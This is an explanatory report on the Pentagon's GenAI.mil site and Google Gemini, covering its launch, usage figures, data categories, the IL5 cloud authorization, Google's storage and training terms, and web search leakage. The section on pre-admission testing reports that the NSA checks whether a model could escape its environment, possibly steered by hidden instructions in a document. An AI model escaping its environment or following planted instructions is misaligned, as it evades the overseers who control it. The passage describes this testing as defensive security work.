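# Security, data and use rules for Google Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

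## What GenAI.mil is and the terms its rules use

GenAI.mil is a website where US military personnel, civilian defense employees and contractors can use commercial artificial intelligence models for their work. The Department of Defense (DoD) opened it to about three million people on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as its only product. The models are generative, which means they produce text, computer code or other output in response to a user's typed request.

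"DoD", "DoW" and "the Pentagon" all mean the same organization. President Trump signed an order in 2025 rebranding the Department of Defense as the Department of War, but an official change of name takes an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department's own documents now use the new name.

Two offices are responsible for the site. Google Cloud (2025) announced that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which gets AI tools to the military, had selected Gemini. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) credits the launch to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in the department's research and engineering office. Both offices answer to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out GenAI platform to all personnel,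 using Google’s Gemini* reports that Michael had recently taken over CDAO, which was formerly independent. CDAO later added a GenAI.mil Task Force under two captains, one from the Army and one from the Air Force. Collins (2026) writes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the task force places technical experts inside operational units to help them work the tools into their routines.

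### What Gemini does there

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more. Gemini for Government is the version Google sells to US agencies. Google Cloud's examples of how the military would use it are mostly office work, such as summarizing policy handbooks or extracting key terms from a statement of work, the document that lists what a contractor must deliver. But one example is producing detailed risk assessments for operational planning.

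The basic function is chat, and the site saves conversations so that users can find them again. MeriTalk, citing a Marine Corps directive, also lists file upload, retrieval from the user's documents, web grounding and deep research.

File upload lets users give the site files to work with. Sean Rugge and Silas Schaeffer, who worked on training for the Marine Corps, tried the site soon after the launch. They report in *A first look at GenAI.mil* that it could read PDF documents, spreadsheets and images, and that it quickly turned one PDF into a PowerPoint presentation. By May 2026, staff had uploaded more than 6.9 million documents, according to CDO Magazine (2026).

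Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) helps a model answer questions from long documents. If a supply sergeant uploads a 300-page regulation and asks what to do about a lost radio, the software first searches the regulation for passages that seem relevant. The model then receives those passages with the question and uses them to write its answer. Without the search, the model would have to rely on its training data, which may be out of date or may not include that regulation. In June 2026 the department began adding a large collection of its own documents to what users could search. CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving the policy search of GAMECHANGER, an older search engine with more than 50,000 defense policy documents, to GenAI.mil.

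Web grounding works the same way, except that the passages come from Google Search. CDAO claimed at the launch that this "dramatically reduces" hallucinations, the false statements that language models state as confidently as true ones, but it gave no figure for the reduction. The site's reminder to double-check everything, noted in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), is a better guide than CDAO's claim to how far a user should trust an answer.

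Deep research is a slower form of web search in which the model splits a broad question into many smaller searches, reads the results, searches again where something is missing, and writes a report. It suits a request like "compare how five allied navies train their divers" better than a request for a phone number.

Early users Rugge and Schaeffer complained that they had to upload the same files again for every new query and could not connect the site to other military software. Schaeffer returned to the site some months later in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. By then it had Google's newer models, image generation, a connection for outside software (which often failed) and a builder for custom agents, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for one task. The model still could not draw on a user's earlier conversations in a new one. Google's newest model reaches the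 military fairly quickly. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, told Nextgov (*Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026) that GenAI.mil users got Gemini 3.1 Pro eight weeks after commercial customers.

### The chatbots that came before

The military used other chatbots before GenAI.mil, and the names of three of them recur in GenAI.mil's rules. NIPRGPT was an experimental chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory announced in June 2024, in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Launches NIPRGPT* (2024). It was named after NIPRNet, the unclassified military network it ran on, and like Gemini it could retrieve passages from documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that it had 700,000 users before the Air Force closed it in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil. CamoGPT was the Army's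 equivalent, and the two services had a brief dispute when the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks. Ask Sage is a commercial product that offers models from several companies. It powers the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, for which units pay by the amount of text they process, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. Unlike the Air Force, which closed its tool, the Army kept at least some access to the models it already had, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

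### The sequence of events

GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, and the military services issued orders to use it within weeks, in January 2026.

- **Summer 2025:** The DoD signs contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.
- **9 December 2025:** GenAI.mil opens with Gemini for Government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sends a memo about it to the whole workforce the same day.
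- **31 December 2025:** The Air Force shuts down NIPRGPT.
- **January 2026:** The Marine Corps and the Navy direct their people to GenAI.mil. By 2 February every military service except the Coast Guard has adopted it.
- **9 February 2026:** The department announces that OpenAI's ChatGPT will join the site.
- **April 2026:** Gemini 3.1 Pro becomes generally available to users, after several weeks as a preview.
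- **31 August 2026:** ChatGPT and xAI's Grok go live next to Gemini.

Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Vincent reports that a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted to put on military use derailed that plan. GenAI.mil and Gemini were in practice the same thing for almost nine months, so any rule written for the site in that time applied to Gemini.

### How many people use it

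According to Dahut, 500,000 people had used the site within a week and a million within a month. CDAO put the total above 1.6 million by late June 2026. In September, James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The only weekly figure, more than 2 million users, is higher than Mazol's total. In *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, Graham (2026) attributes that figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer.

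The two September figures cannot both be right, since weekly users cannot outnumber total users. Mazol's total may have been out of date. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number at the start of July, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

A more common mistake is to treat the total number of users as a daily figure. Michael said in June that one and a half million people were "using AI every day", and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users. That is very hard to believe, because two weeks later CDAO's count of everyone who had ever used the site was just over 1.6 million, so nearly all of them would have had to use it every day. Mazol's figure of half a million is much more plausible.

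The starting figure is also doubtful. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Michael counts 80,000 AI users in the department in December 2025. Mazol gives the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. Mazol's date fits better, since NIPRGPT alone had 700,000 users by the time it closed. The growth since the launch is real, but much of it must come from people switching from a chatbot they already had.

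### Kinds of data

Most of the rules for GenAI.mil govern what a user may type or upload, and they rely on a few official categories, starting with classified and unclassified information. Information is classified when the government has formally decided that its release could harm national security, and the three levels depend on how bad the harm would be. Everything else is unclassified, but much of it is sensitive for other reasons, and the law or government policy requires staff to protect it.

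| Term | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Classified information whose release could damage national security | The performance limits of an older radar |
| Secret | Classified information whose release could do serious damage | The plan for a coming operation |
| Top Secret | Classified information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage | A report that would expose a spy |
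| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Information that is not classified but that law or policy requires staff to protect | A repair manual for a military aircraft that export law keeps from foreign buyers |
| Personally identifiable information (PII) | Information that identifies a person, or that someone could link to one | A unit's call list with names, home addresses and phone numbers |
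| Protected health information (PHI) | Health information about an identifiable person that falls under US health privacy rules | A military clinic's record of a soldier's knee surgery |

The last three overlap. The clinic's record is PHI, it contains PII (at least the soldier's name), and the military would normally handle all of it as CUI. For a time, though, GenAI.mil's approval for CUI did not cover all three, because some of the rules set personal and medical data apart from the rest of CUI.

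### Networks and the card

The military keeps these kinds of data on separate computer networks. NIPRNet is for unclassified work such as email, travel claims and personnel paperwork, and it may carry CUI. SIPRNet is for information up to Secret, and JWICS handles Top Secret. An officer who works with both unclassified and classified material often has two computers on the desk, one for each network. When someone puts information on a system not approved to hold it, such as a paragraph from a Secret plan in a NIPRNet email, the military calls it a spill, which has to be cleaned up.

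GenAI.mil opened on NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. Its tools were approved for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and for Impact Level 5, the department's highest security level for unclassified data in a commercial cloud. Rugge and Schaeffer considered this the site's greatest strength because staff could finally use generative AI on official work without risking a spill. That holds only for unclassified material, so a Secret document is still unsafe to upload even though the site is a military one.

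To use GenAI.mil, a person needs a common access card (CAC), the identity card with a chip that service members, defense civilians and many contractors carry. The user puts the card into a reader and types a PIN. The same card also logs the user in to the computer and most other military sites. Lopez reports that GenAI.mil admits only people who have a card and are on the nonclassified network. This excludes the general public, as well as a soldier's spouse or a retired colonel, who carry different identity cards. The Coast Guard is a military service, but it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton. DefenseScoop reported in February 2026 that Coast Guard personnel could apparently still reach GenAI.mil from their government devices.

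## Networks and classification levels: the Impact Level 5 authorization

Gemini is a cloud service that runs on computers Google owns, which the military reaches over a network. When a sergeant in Germany uploads a repair manual to GenAI.mil, the manual goes to a Google data center in the United States. The site's approval at Impact Level 5 (IL5) determines whether the sergeant may upload it. The approval also sets many rules for Google, such as who may work on those computers.

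The levels come from the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), a rulebook for companies that want to sell cloud services to the military. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's shared networks, publishes the guide.

### The four levels

The levels have the numbers 2, 4, 5 and 6. (The department folded levels 1 and 3 into the others years ago.)

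| Level | Data it admits | Who may share the cloud | Company staff who may have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and some low-sensitivity information that is not CUI | Anyone | People of any nationality |
| IL4 | CUI and other nonpublic mission data | US federal, state, local and tribal governments, their contractors, and sometimes other companies | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents |
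| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them | The same as IL4, with stricter background checks |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies and their contractors, on dedicated hardware | US citizens only |

Both IL4 and IL5 can hold CUI. IL5 is for CUI that needs extra protection because a law requires it or the information's owner considers it necessary. It also covers unclassified national security systems, which are computer systems used for work such as intelligence or commanding forces. Each organization's authorizing official, a senior person who accepts security risks on its behalf, chooses the level. Two commands could therefore put very similar maintenance records at different levels without breaking a rule.

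A service authorized at one Impact Level is automatically authorized at the lower ones, so an IL5 service may also hold public information. The scale goes up to Secret, and Top Secret systems follow other rules.

### What IL5 requires of a company

The requirement to keep military data apart from other customers' data is the least clear. Cloud companies normally run many customers' work on the same machines and use software to keep it apart, which is called logical separation. Physical separation means using different machines. One passage of DISA's guide allows logical separation at IL2, IL4 and IL5. This is hard to reconcile with another passage, specifically about IL5, that requires physical separation from every customer outside the federal government. DISA added a note that it was reviewing the stricter passage with the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting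 the government's most sensitive systems.

Military data must stay in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or US outlying areas, unless it is on the military's own premises or an authorizing official allows an exception. DISA wants to prevent foreign governments from seizing the data.

Company staff with access to customer data must be US persons, and at IL5 they generally need a Tier 4 background investigation, which is used for high-risk positions of public trust. Staff who keep the service running without access to customer data need only a Tier 2 investigation.

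This rule did not stop Microsoft from using engineers in China to maintain government systems for nearly a decade, ProPublica found. US-based "digital escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge what they were doing. In September 2025 the department changed its guide. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, escorts must understand the technology they supervise, and companies must log each command along with the engineer's country of origin. The new rules still seem to allow engineers from friendly foreign countries, although Hegseth had written that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" have access. A later law effectively codified the change, according to ProPublica. Google told ProPublica that its public sector business had no escort program and that the staff on its sensitive systems met the government's citizenship,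 location and clearance requirements.

People on NIPRNet reach an IL5 service through private links and checkpoints that the department controls. Before approving a service, DISA checks whether someone could use the company's own internet connection as a back door into NIPRNet. The service also has to keep working if the department cuts itself off from the internet during a war or a cyberattack, so a user should still be able to ask Gemini about an uploaded manual at such a time.

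Cloud services also make spills harder to clean up. When someone puts a Secret paragraph on an ordinary office computer, technicians can wipe or destroy the disk. In a cloud there may be several copies, on disks that also hold other customers' data, and it can be impossible to find them all. DISA's preferred remedy is to keep the data encrypted and delete the key after a spill, which makes every copy unreadable. The customer usually doesn't control the storage behind a finished application like a chatbot, so the company must supply the deletion tools and a cleanup plan. A user who pastes Secret text into Gemini therefore shouldn't just delete the chat, and DISA treats the spill as an incident that someone has to report immediately.

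### FedRAMP High, IL5 and the authority to operate

Google advertises Gemini for Government as both "FedRAMP High" and IL5, which are different standards. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks cloud services for the whole federal government, so that each agency doesn't have to do the whole review itself. High is its strictest set of requirements. IL5 adds the military's own requirements to FedRAMP High, including those for national security systems. FedRAMP High alone is enough for IL2, but a service needs further review for IL4 and much more for IL5.

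Neither approval is enough for the military to start using a service. DISA describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. A part of the DoD sponsors the service.
2. An independent assessment company tests it against the FedRAMP requirements and the military's additions.
3. DISA's own assessors review the results and write up the remaining risk.
4. DISA's authorizing official grants a provisional authorization at a particular Impact Level.
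5. The organization that wants to use the service grants an authority to operate (ATO), in which its own authorizing official accepts the risk of putting its information there.

"Certified for IL5" normally refers to step 4. The authorization is provisional because DISA has judged the company's service but not how any particular customer will use it. The ATO covers the rest, such as who gets an account and what they may do with it. A single ATO can cover all users of a department-wide service.

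A provisional authorization applies to a specific service, not a whole company. Gemini for Government is built on Gemini Enterprise, a search and chat product. In an April 2026 list from Google Cloud, the entry for Gemini Enterprise leaves out NotebookLM Enterprise, a tool for studying a set of documents. DISA was also still reviewing Google's service for tuning models, which means training them further on a customer's own examples. So Gemini's approval doesn't mean that every Google product with AI is safe for CUI.

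Agencies can deploy Gemini for Government at different authorization levels, so the name alone doesn't show what data a deployment may handle. Google Cloud offers one version under a low FedRAMP authorization that covers only information fit for public release. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* describes another for FedRAMP High and IL4. A document allowed in the Pentagon's Gemini may therefore be prohibited in a civilian agency's version.

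Google's public documents are inconsistent about whether Gemini Enterprise is authorized at IL5. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* includes it among the services in scope. But Google Cloud's *Data Boundary for Impact Level 5 (IL5)*, the technical page for customers who set up IL5 work, lists only the service that supplies the Gemini models, with a warning that any product not listed has not met the IL5 controls. The most likely explanation is that the technical list is out of date. Google said at the launch that it would deploy Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil at IL5, and the department's press releases in August 2026 indicated that all three model families on the site had cleared that level, as Vincent reported.

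### How Google separates the military's data

Google got its IL5 authorization in December 2022, three years before GenAI.mil opened. Palmer and Manfra (2022), in *Announcing Google Cloud support for Impact Level 5 (IL5) workloads*, called the design behind it a "software-defined community cloud". A community cloud serves a particular group of customers, in this case government. "Software-defined" means that Google creates it with settings and encryption inside its ordinary commercial cloud, whereas a more traditional design would use separate data centers.

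The tool for this is Assured Workloads. A customer creates a special folder and runs all of its IL5 work inside it. According to Google Cloud, the folder comes with these restrictions:

- New storage and computing can only go in Google's US regions.
- Only products on the approved list will run.
- Many services must encrypt stored data with a key that the customer manages, in place of Google's own.
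- Requests for technical support go to US persons in the United States.

An administrator can loosen these restrictions by adding a foreign region to the list of permitted locations, and Google warns that data could then end up outside the compliant boundary. BigQuery, Google's database for analyzing large amounts of data, does not stop someone from querying an IL5 dataset from a project outside the boundary. Google leaves it to the customer to prevent this. Ordinary GenAI.mil users presumably never see these settings, so the concern is what the site's administrators do.

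It is unclear how this meets the stricter of DISA's two rules on separation. According to Google Cloud, Assured Workloads needs no physical infrastructure separate from the company's public cloud data centers. Those data centers also serve customers outside the federal government. DISA may have applied the more lenient rule. Alternatively, Google could comply with the stricter rule by reserving some machines for government work in a shared building, because DISA's guide defines infrastructure as servers, storage and networks, and below IL6 the building they stand in doesn't matter. Google has said that DISA assessed "physical, logical, and cryptographic isolation controls", a phrase that also appears in DefenseScoop's *DISA approves Google to host more sensitive DOD cloud data*. This wording fits the second explanation slightly better but doesn't prove it.

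Google also sells an air-gapped appliance that doesn't have this ambiguity. It is a computer that can run with no outside connection, and the military has sole custody of the hardware. Google Cloud argues that the appliance satisfies the same section of DISA's guide because it has only one customer.

### The case for each design

Google's main argument for the software design is that it keeps government customers up to date. Palmer and Manfra say these customers get new hardware, new services and security fixes without delay because they use the same foundation as commercial customers. A physically separate cloud needs its own copy of everything, which someone has to update. Google Cloud has contrasted its approach with that of rivals that offer a limited set of services in a few isolated "government cloud" regions.

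The other advantage is scale, which matters more for AI than for most software because large language models need many specialized chips. Sembower (2023) pointed out that IL5 customers could use any of Google's US regions, including one of the largest machine learning hubs open to the public. A small government-only site would probably have fewer chips and older models. All of this comes from people who sell the product, but the argument is reasonable. Even with shared infrastructure, updates aren't instant. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil eight weeks after it reached commercial customers.

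The case for separate hardware comes from the risks DISA lists for shared clouds. An attacker could rent space on a machine that also holds military data, then exploit a flaw in the software that separates the customers. An attacker could also get in through the systems the company uses to manage all its customers at once. And if the police seize a disk because of what one customer stored on it, they may take another customer's data with it. Good configuration and encryption reduce these risks, but DISA warns that the remaining risk "may or may not be acceptable". Separate hardware prevents an attacker from renting space on the same machine as the military.

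Neither dedicated nor shared servers do much to protect against the company's own staff, because an engineer with administrator rights can do harm as easily on either. The episode with Microsoft's engineers is therefore relevant to both designs.

For a chatbot that handles CUI, the software design seems defensible. DISA has examined it, and the alternative would probably give staff a worse model, which might tempt some of them to use a public chatbot. The case for it weakens as the data gets more sensitive. At IL6, DISA requires dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work, which software settings cannot replace.

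### Who can reach the site

The military controls the other end of the connection by requiring both a common access card and its unclassified network, NIPRNet. The card identifies the user, and the network requirement keeps traffic on links that the department monitors. A contractor with a valid card is locked out when using hotel Wi-Fi with no connection to the military network, as is a visitor at a NIPRNet computer without a card.

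Many military systems also require users to work on government-furnished equipment, meaning a computer that the government owns and issues. Lopez mentions only the card and the network. In practice, the network requirement usually means using a government computer, since most computers on NIPRNet are government property. But the military has some ways to reach its network from a personal device, such as a remote desktop. Staff who want to use GenAI.mil that way may need to check their organization's rules first.

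These restrictions can slow staff down. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's estimate that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not connect to the official's inbox or to other software. The estimate is probably generous, but it shows why some staff might want to take their work to a commercial chatbot, which would be a spill if the work included CUI.

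### Testing before a model joins the site

The IL5 process was designed for cloud services in general, and most of it would apply equally to an email system. How the military tests the AI model itself is much less well known. The best account, in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), comes from one unnamed former defense official who took part in such tests.

The official called the process "arduous". The military first has to build an environment for the model, which means finding the computing power, keeping track of users and their different security conditions, compiling the data the model will use, and anticipating what people will ask for. While DISA builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could break in and ways the model could get out.

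Testing for escape is unusual because it treats the model as a possible source of trouble, rather than as software to protect from break-ins. The official did not explain what would count as an escape. It might mean that the model reaches files or networks outside its environment, by accident or because a user or a hidden instruction in a document led it there.

Military Times also reported that DISA and the NSA take part in the testing, but it relied on the same former official, so the claim has only one source. The official was speaking around the time of ChatGPT's arrival, and it is unclear whether the description also covered Gemini's tests. Neither report gives results or the criteria for passing. The tests the official described were about security, so they are not evidence that a model's answers are accurate.

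ChatGPT's timetable gives some idea of how long admission takes. Work on a version for CUI began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July, but it went live on 31 August. Nextgov describes the wait as months of security testing, though some of that time must have gone into building the separate version.

### Where three documents may go

Suppose an officer in a helicopter squadron wants an AI model's help with three documents. One is a public notice about a road closure near the base. Another is the squadron's maintenance schedule, which is CUI. The last is a Secret plan for the squadron's next deployment.

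| Document | Lowest level that may hold it | Gemini on GenAI.mil? |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | IL2 | Yes |
| CUI maintenance schedule | IL4, or IL5 if its owner requires that | Yes |
| Secret deployment plan | IL6 | No |

The notice could go almost anywhere, including a suitable commercial service with a FedRAMP Moderate authorization. The officer may upload the schedule to GenAI.mil but not to a personal Gemini account, even if both use the same model, because the approval covers the place where Google runs the model. The officer has a Secret clearance but still has to keep the deployment plan on SIPRNet or another network approved for Secret.

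If the maintenance schedule also listed the mechanics' home addresses and noted that one of them can't lift heavy parts because of a back injury, it would still be unclassified. But Military Times reports that the Navy's guidance allows CUI on GenAI.mil while prohibiting personally identifiable and protected health information. A Navy officer who follows that guidance must therefore take those details out first.

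The IL5 approval doesn't override a rule like the Navy's. An Impact Level sets the most sensitive data that a service is secure enough to hold, but it doesn't oblige anyone to allow all the data below that limit. In its description of IL4, DISA warns that some types of CUI may need a further assessment on top of the provisional authorization, and gives privacy as the example. A service can be well protected against hackers and still be the wrong place for medical records, perhaps because too many colleagues could see them.

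Combining documents can also create a classification problem. Under US rules, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. One squadron's maintenance schedule may be CUI, while a summary of every squadron's schedule could show how many helicopters the country can fly next month. Gemini makes such summaries easy to produce, and IL5 approval doesn't help users spot the problem.

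The approval also doesn't settle what the military may use Gemini for. When NOTUS asked the Pentagon about targeting and weapons work for its article *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, an official replied that the tools on GenAI.mil are certified for CUI. The reply addressed the sensitivity of data, which isn't really what NOTUS had asked about.

### Gemini on classified networks

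Google can run Gemini on Secret data, but through a different product from the one behind GenAI.mil. That product, Google Distributed Cloud, is a version of Google's cloud that customers can run in their own buildings, and its air-gapped form has no internet connection. Palmer (2025) announced in May 2025 that the air-gapped products had received an IL6 authorization, adding to an existing Top Secret accreditation. Google later made the Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped version, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* describes Gemini on a hosted version as cleared for Secret and Top Secret work.

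So Google had permission to host Secret data for the military, and it had a version of Gemini that could run in a suitable environment. That doesn't show that the department used either. An authorization allows an organization to install a service, but many authorized services get little use. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* also shows that approval applies to individual services, as it does at IL5.

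The military uses other commercial models on classified systems. In September 2026 Michael said that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month. He named ChatGPT and Grok as replacements on Maven, Palantir's software for military intelligence and operations. He said users there liked ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. In the remarks that Vincent quotes, Michael mentions Gemini only in a hypothetical, asking what would have happened if the Pentagon had relied on it alone and it had fallen behind.

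The evidence doesn't establish whether Gemini was running on a classified DoD network by December 2026, or under what agreement. Michael was comparing models on one system and didn't give a full list of suppliers, so his comparison doesn't show that Gemini is absent from classified networks. Google's 2025 contract with the department doesn't prove that Gemini was deployed on any particular network.

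Even if Gemini runs on a classified network, that does not change what people may put into GenAI.mil. Vincent notes that the department's classified and unclassified systems differ in their suppliers, security levels and ways of installing the models. Military Times describes GenAI.mil as a platform for unclassified work, separate from the classified AI tools the department is developing for combat.

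Hegseth said in January 2026 that the department planned to put leading AI models on both its unclassified and classified networks, according to HODL FM, a minor news site. By September the department had at least partly done so, with ChatGPT and Grok on Maven, which is separate from GenAI.mil. GenAI.mil itself stayed at IL5, so officers still couldn't use it to work on plans classified Secret.

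## What happens to the data: Google's terms and the web search feature

Suppose the officer from the helicopter squadron uploads the maintenance schedule, which is CUI, and asks Gemini which aircraft are due for inspection during next month's exercise. Neither the Pentagon nor Google has published a full account of how GenAI.mil handles such a request. But Google's manuals for government customers cover most parts of the system, so the request's path can be reconstructed with a few gaps.

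### One prompt, from the browser to the chat history

1. The officer logs in with a common access card on a NIPRNet computer, types the question and attaches the schedule. The department has documented this step.
2. The portal passes the request to Google's cloud. Google Cloud tells IL5 customers to keep such an application off the open internet, and to check the user's identity and the security of the user's device before letting traffic through. The Pentagon probably does this, but it hasn't published its setup.
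3. The request reaches the department's part of the cloud. Google Cloud requires agencies to run Gemini for Government inside an Assured Workloads folder and to choose a US location. Google wrote those instructions for FedRAMP High and IL4, so applying them to the Pentagon's IL5 version is an inference, though a fairly safe one.
4. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies the model with the schedule's passages about inspections. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, confirms this step. The file itself is probably in the same US folder, but that is also an inference.
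5. Gemini writes the answer. By default, Google's models keep recent text in memory for up to 24 hours so that they can respond faster. It isn't public whether the Pentagon has left this on.
6. The site saves the conversation. The guide for Marines confirms this, but not where the site stores chats or for how long.

By the end, parts of the schedule may exist in the uploaded file, in the model's temporary memory and in the saved chat. No public document explains whether deleting the chat also deletes the uploaded file.

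### The promise not to train

At the launch, Google Cloud promised that the military's data is "never used to train Google's public models". This matters because a model can memorize parts of its training data. If Google trained the consumer version of Gemini on the maintenance schedule, a stranger might later obtain some of it by asking the right question. Answering the officer's question doesn't create this risk, because the model only reads the schedule as part of the request and does not learn from it permanently.

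Because of the word "public," the press release's promise doesn't cover models that Google doesn't offer to the public, such as one it might build for the government alone. Google's standard terms cover more models. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a Google Cloud document about the service that supplies the models to Gemini for Government, Google promises not to use customers' data to train or fine-tune "any AI/ML models" without the customer's permission or instruction. But these terms let a customer agree to training, an exception the press release doesn't include.

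The two statements are compatible if the department can ask Google to tune a private model on military data. A Gemini model tuned to handle Army abbreviations would be useful, and Google has a tuning service, which DISA was still reviewing in April 2026. There is no public evidence that the department has asked for this. Most likely Google used "public" loosely, to reassure people that their work wouldn't appear in the consumer version of Gemini. However, the Pentagon's contract isn't public, and it may differ from both the press release and Google's standard terms.

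Google's promise doesn't bind the department either, which could train a model of its own on its users' chats.

### What Google may store

Google could keep its promise about training and still store a prompt or let an employee read it. The table gives Google's standard arrangements for the Gemini models, but the Pentagon may have changed these arrangements by contract.

| What Google keeps | For how long | Can the customer prevent it? |
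|---|---|---|
| Recent text, in memory | Up to 24 hours | Yes |
| Data computed from recent text, on disk | Up to 24 hours | Yes |
| Deep research sessions | 7 days | No, but the customer can delete a session sooner |
| Queries sent to the ordinary Google Search feature | Up to 3 days | Only by not using the feature |
| Prompts that Google's filters flag as possible abuse | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
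| A full log of requests and answers, in the customer's own database | No limit given | Yes, it is off unless the customer turns it on |

The copy on disk is a problem for government customers because Google encrypts it with its own keys and doesn't support customer-managed keys. Google Cloud suggests that agencies consider turning off this storage, as well as the "memory" feature, which lets Gemini use what it learned about a user in earlier chats. Memory is probably turned off on GenAI.mil, which would explain why Schaeffer found that the model there couldn't draw on previous conversations.

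A Google employee is most likely to see a prompt through abuse monitoring. If an automatic filter finds a prompt suspicious, Google Cloud may store it, and authorized staff may read it to decide whether the customer broke Google's rules. A bomb disposal technician's routine question could easily set off a filter designed for the public. However, this logging applies only to customers on Google's ordinary online terms. Google Cloud (2019) wrote a version of its master terms for US government buyers, and a customer as large as the Pentagon would normally have an agreement of this kind. GenAI.mil is therefore probably exempt, but nobody has confirmed it.

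The Marine Corps named deep research as a current function of GenAI.mil in January 2026, but in September Google Cloud still listed its Deep Research agent as under DISA review for IL4. The department may have accepted the feature under its own authority to operate, or GenAI.mil may use a different version. If it uses the standard version, Google keeps each session's prompts and search results for a week unless someone deletes them sooner.

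Google's terms are also much weaker for products still in preview. Its service terms exclude previews from the usual commitments on where data stays, though the ban on training without permission still applies. Google Cloud also advises customers not to use previews for personal or legally regulated data unless it has told them otherwise. CUI seems to fall under that warning. New models often start as previews, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so a department that wants the latest model quickly has to check which terms apply.

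### Data sovereignty controls

Google also advertised "IL5 data sovereignty controls" for GenAI.mil. Sovereignty here means that the customer, rather than the cloud company or a foreign government, decides where its data goes and who can open it. According to the announcement, the platform "enables" the department to implement the controls, so they depend partly on the department's own administrators, who have to set them up and maintain them.

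Google Cloud describes several security measures in its guide to running Gemini at IL5. Customers must put a perimeter around the systems that hold sensitive data, to stop anyone from copying it out. The staff who manage the encryption keys should not have permission to decrypt the data, so that no single administrator can do both. Records of who logged in, who opened which data and who changed a setting go into storage where nobody can alter them.

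Certain models run only through a "global endpoint", which can process a request in any Google region worldwide. Customers who need their data to stay in one country have to block those models themselves. If an administrator missed one, the squadron's schedule could go to a data center abroad, even though the stored files were all in the United States. Within the country, Google may copy stored data between its regions for purposes such as backup, debugging and security.

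Agencies also can't switch off some features that DISA and FedRAMP haven't authorized, and Google advises them to train staff not to use these. A month before GenAI.mil opened, Google Cloud warned that using such a feature would make an agency's environment noncompliant. By September 2026, it only recommended doing a risk assessment first. Google also softened its instructions on features that agencies can switch off, from saying they "must" disable them to saying they "may need to". The new wording gives agencies more freedom, but it makes Google's manuals less reliable as a guide to how the Pentagon has configured the site.

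The manuals sometimes conflict. For example, the IL5 guide requires Model Armor, a Google filter that looks for malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. But the deployment guidance tells IL4 customers to turn it off, and DISA's review is still unfinished.

### How a web search leaves the chat

Now suppose the officer asks whether the manufacturer has issued any warnings about a rotor part in the schedule. The answer isn't in the uploaded file, so Gemini can use web grounding. It first turns the request into one or more short search queries. In an example from Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise*, a question about a tropical plant leads to the query "What's a monstera?"

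The officer's query would have to reveal more, because a useful one would name the part and the type of helicopter. Anyone who saw it could guess that a squadron was worried about that part. A query can therefore disclose information from a CUI document without quoting it.

How much this matters depends on which of two Google products does the searching. Grounding with Google Search uses the full, most current index of the web. Google logs the queries for up to three days, along with contextual information the customer sends with the prompt, and customers can't turn this off. Google says it doesn't train on the logs or link them to a customer or user. *Configure grounding for Gemini Cloud Assist*, a Google Cloud document about another Gemini product, adds that this kind of search doesn't support Google's commitments on data location or customer-managed encryption keys.

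Web Grounding for Enterprise searches a smaller index that Google selects for customers in health care, finance and government. Google says that it stores no customer data and that customers can put the service inside their security perimeter. Since the passages come from Google's index, the people who run the websites presumably never learn that someone at the Pentagon was interested in them. Google admits that answers may be worse.

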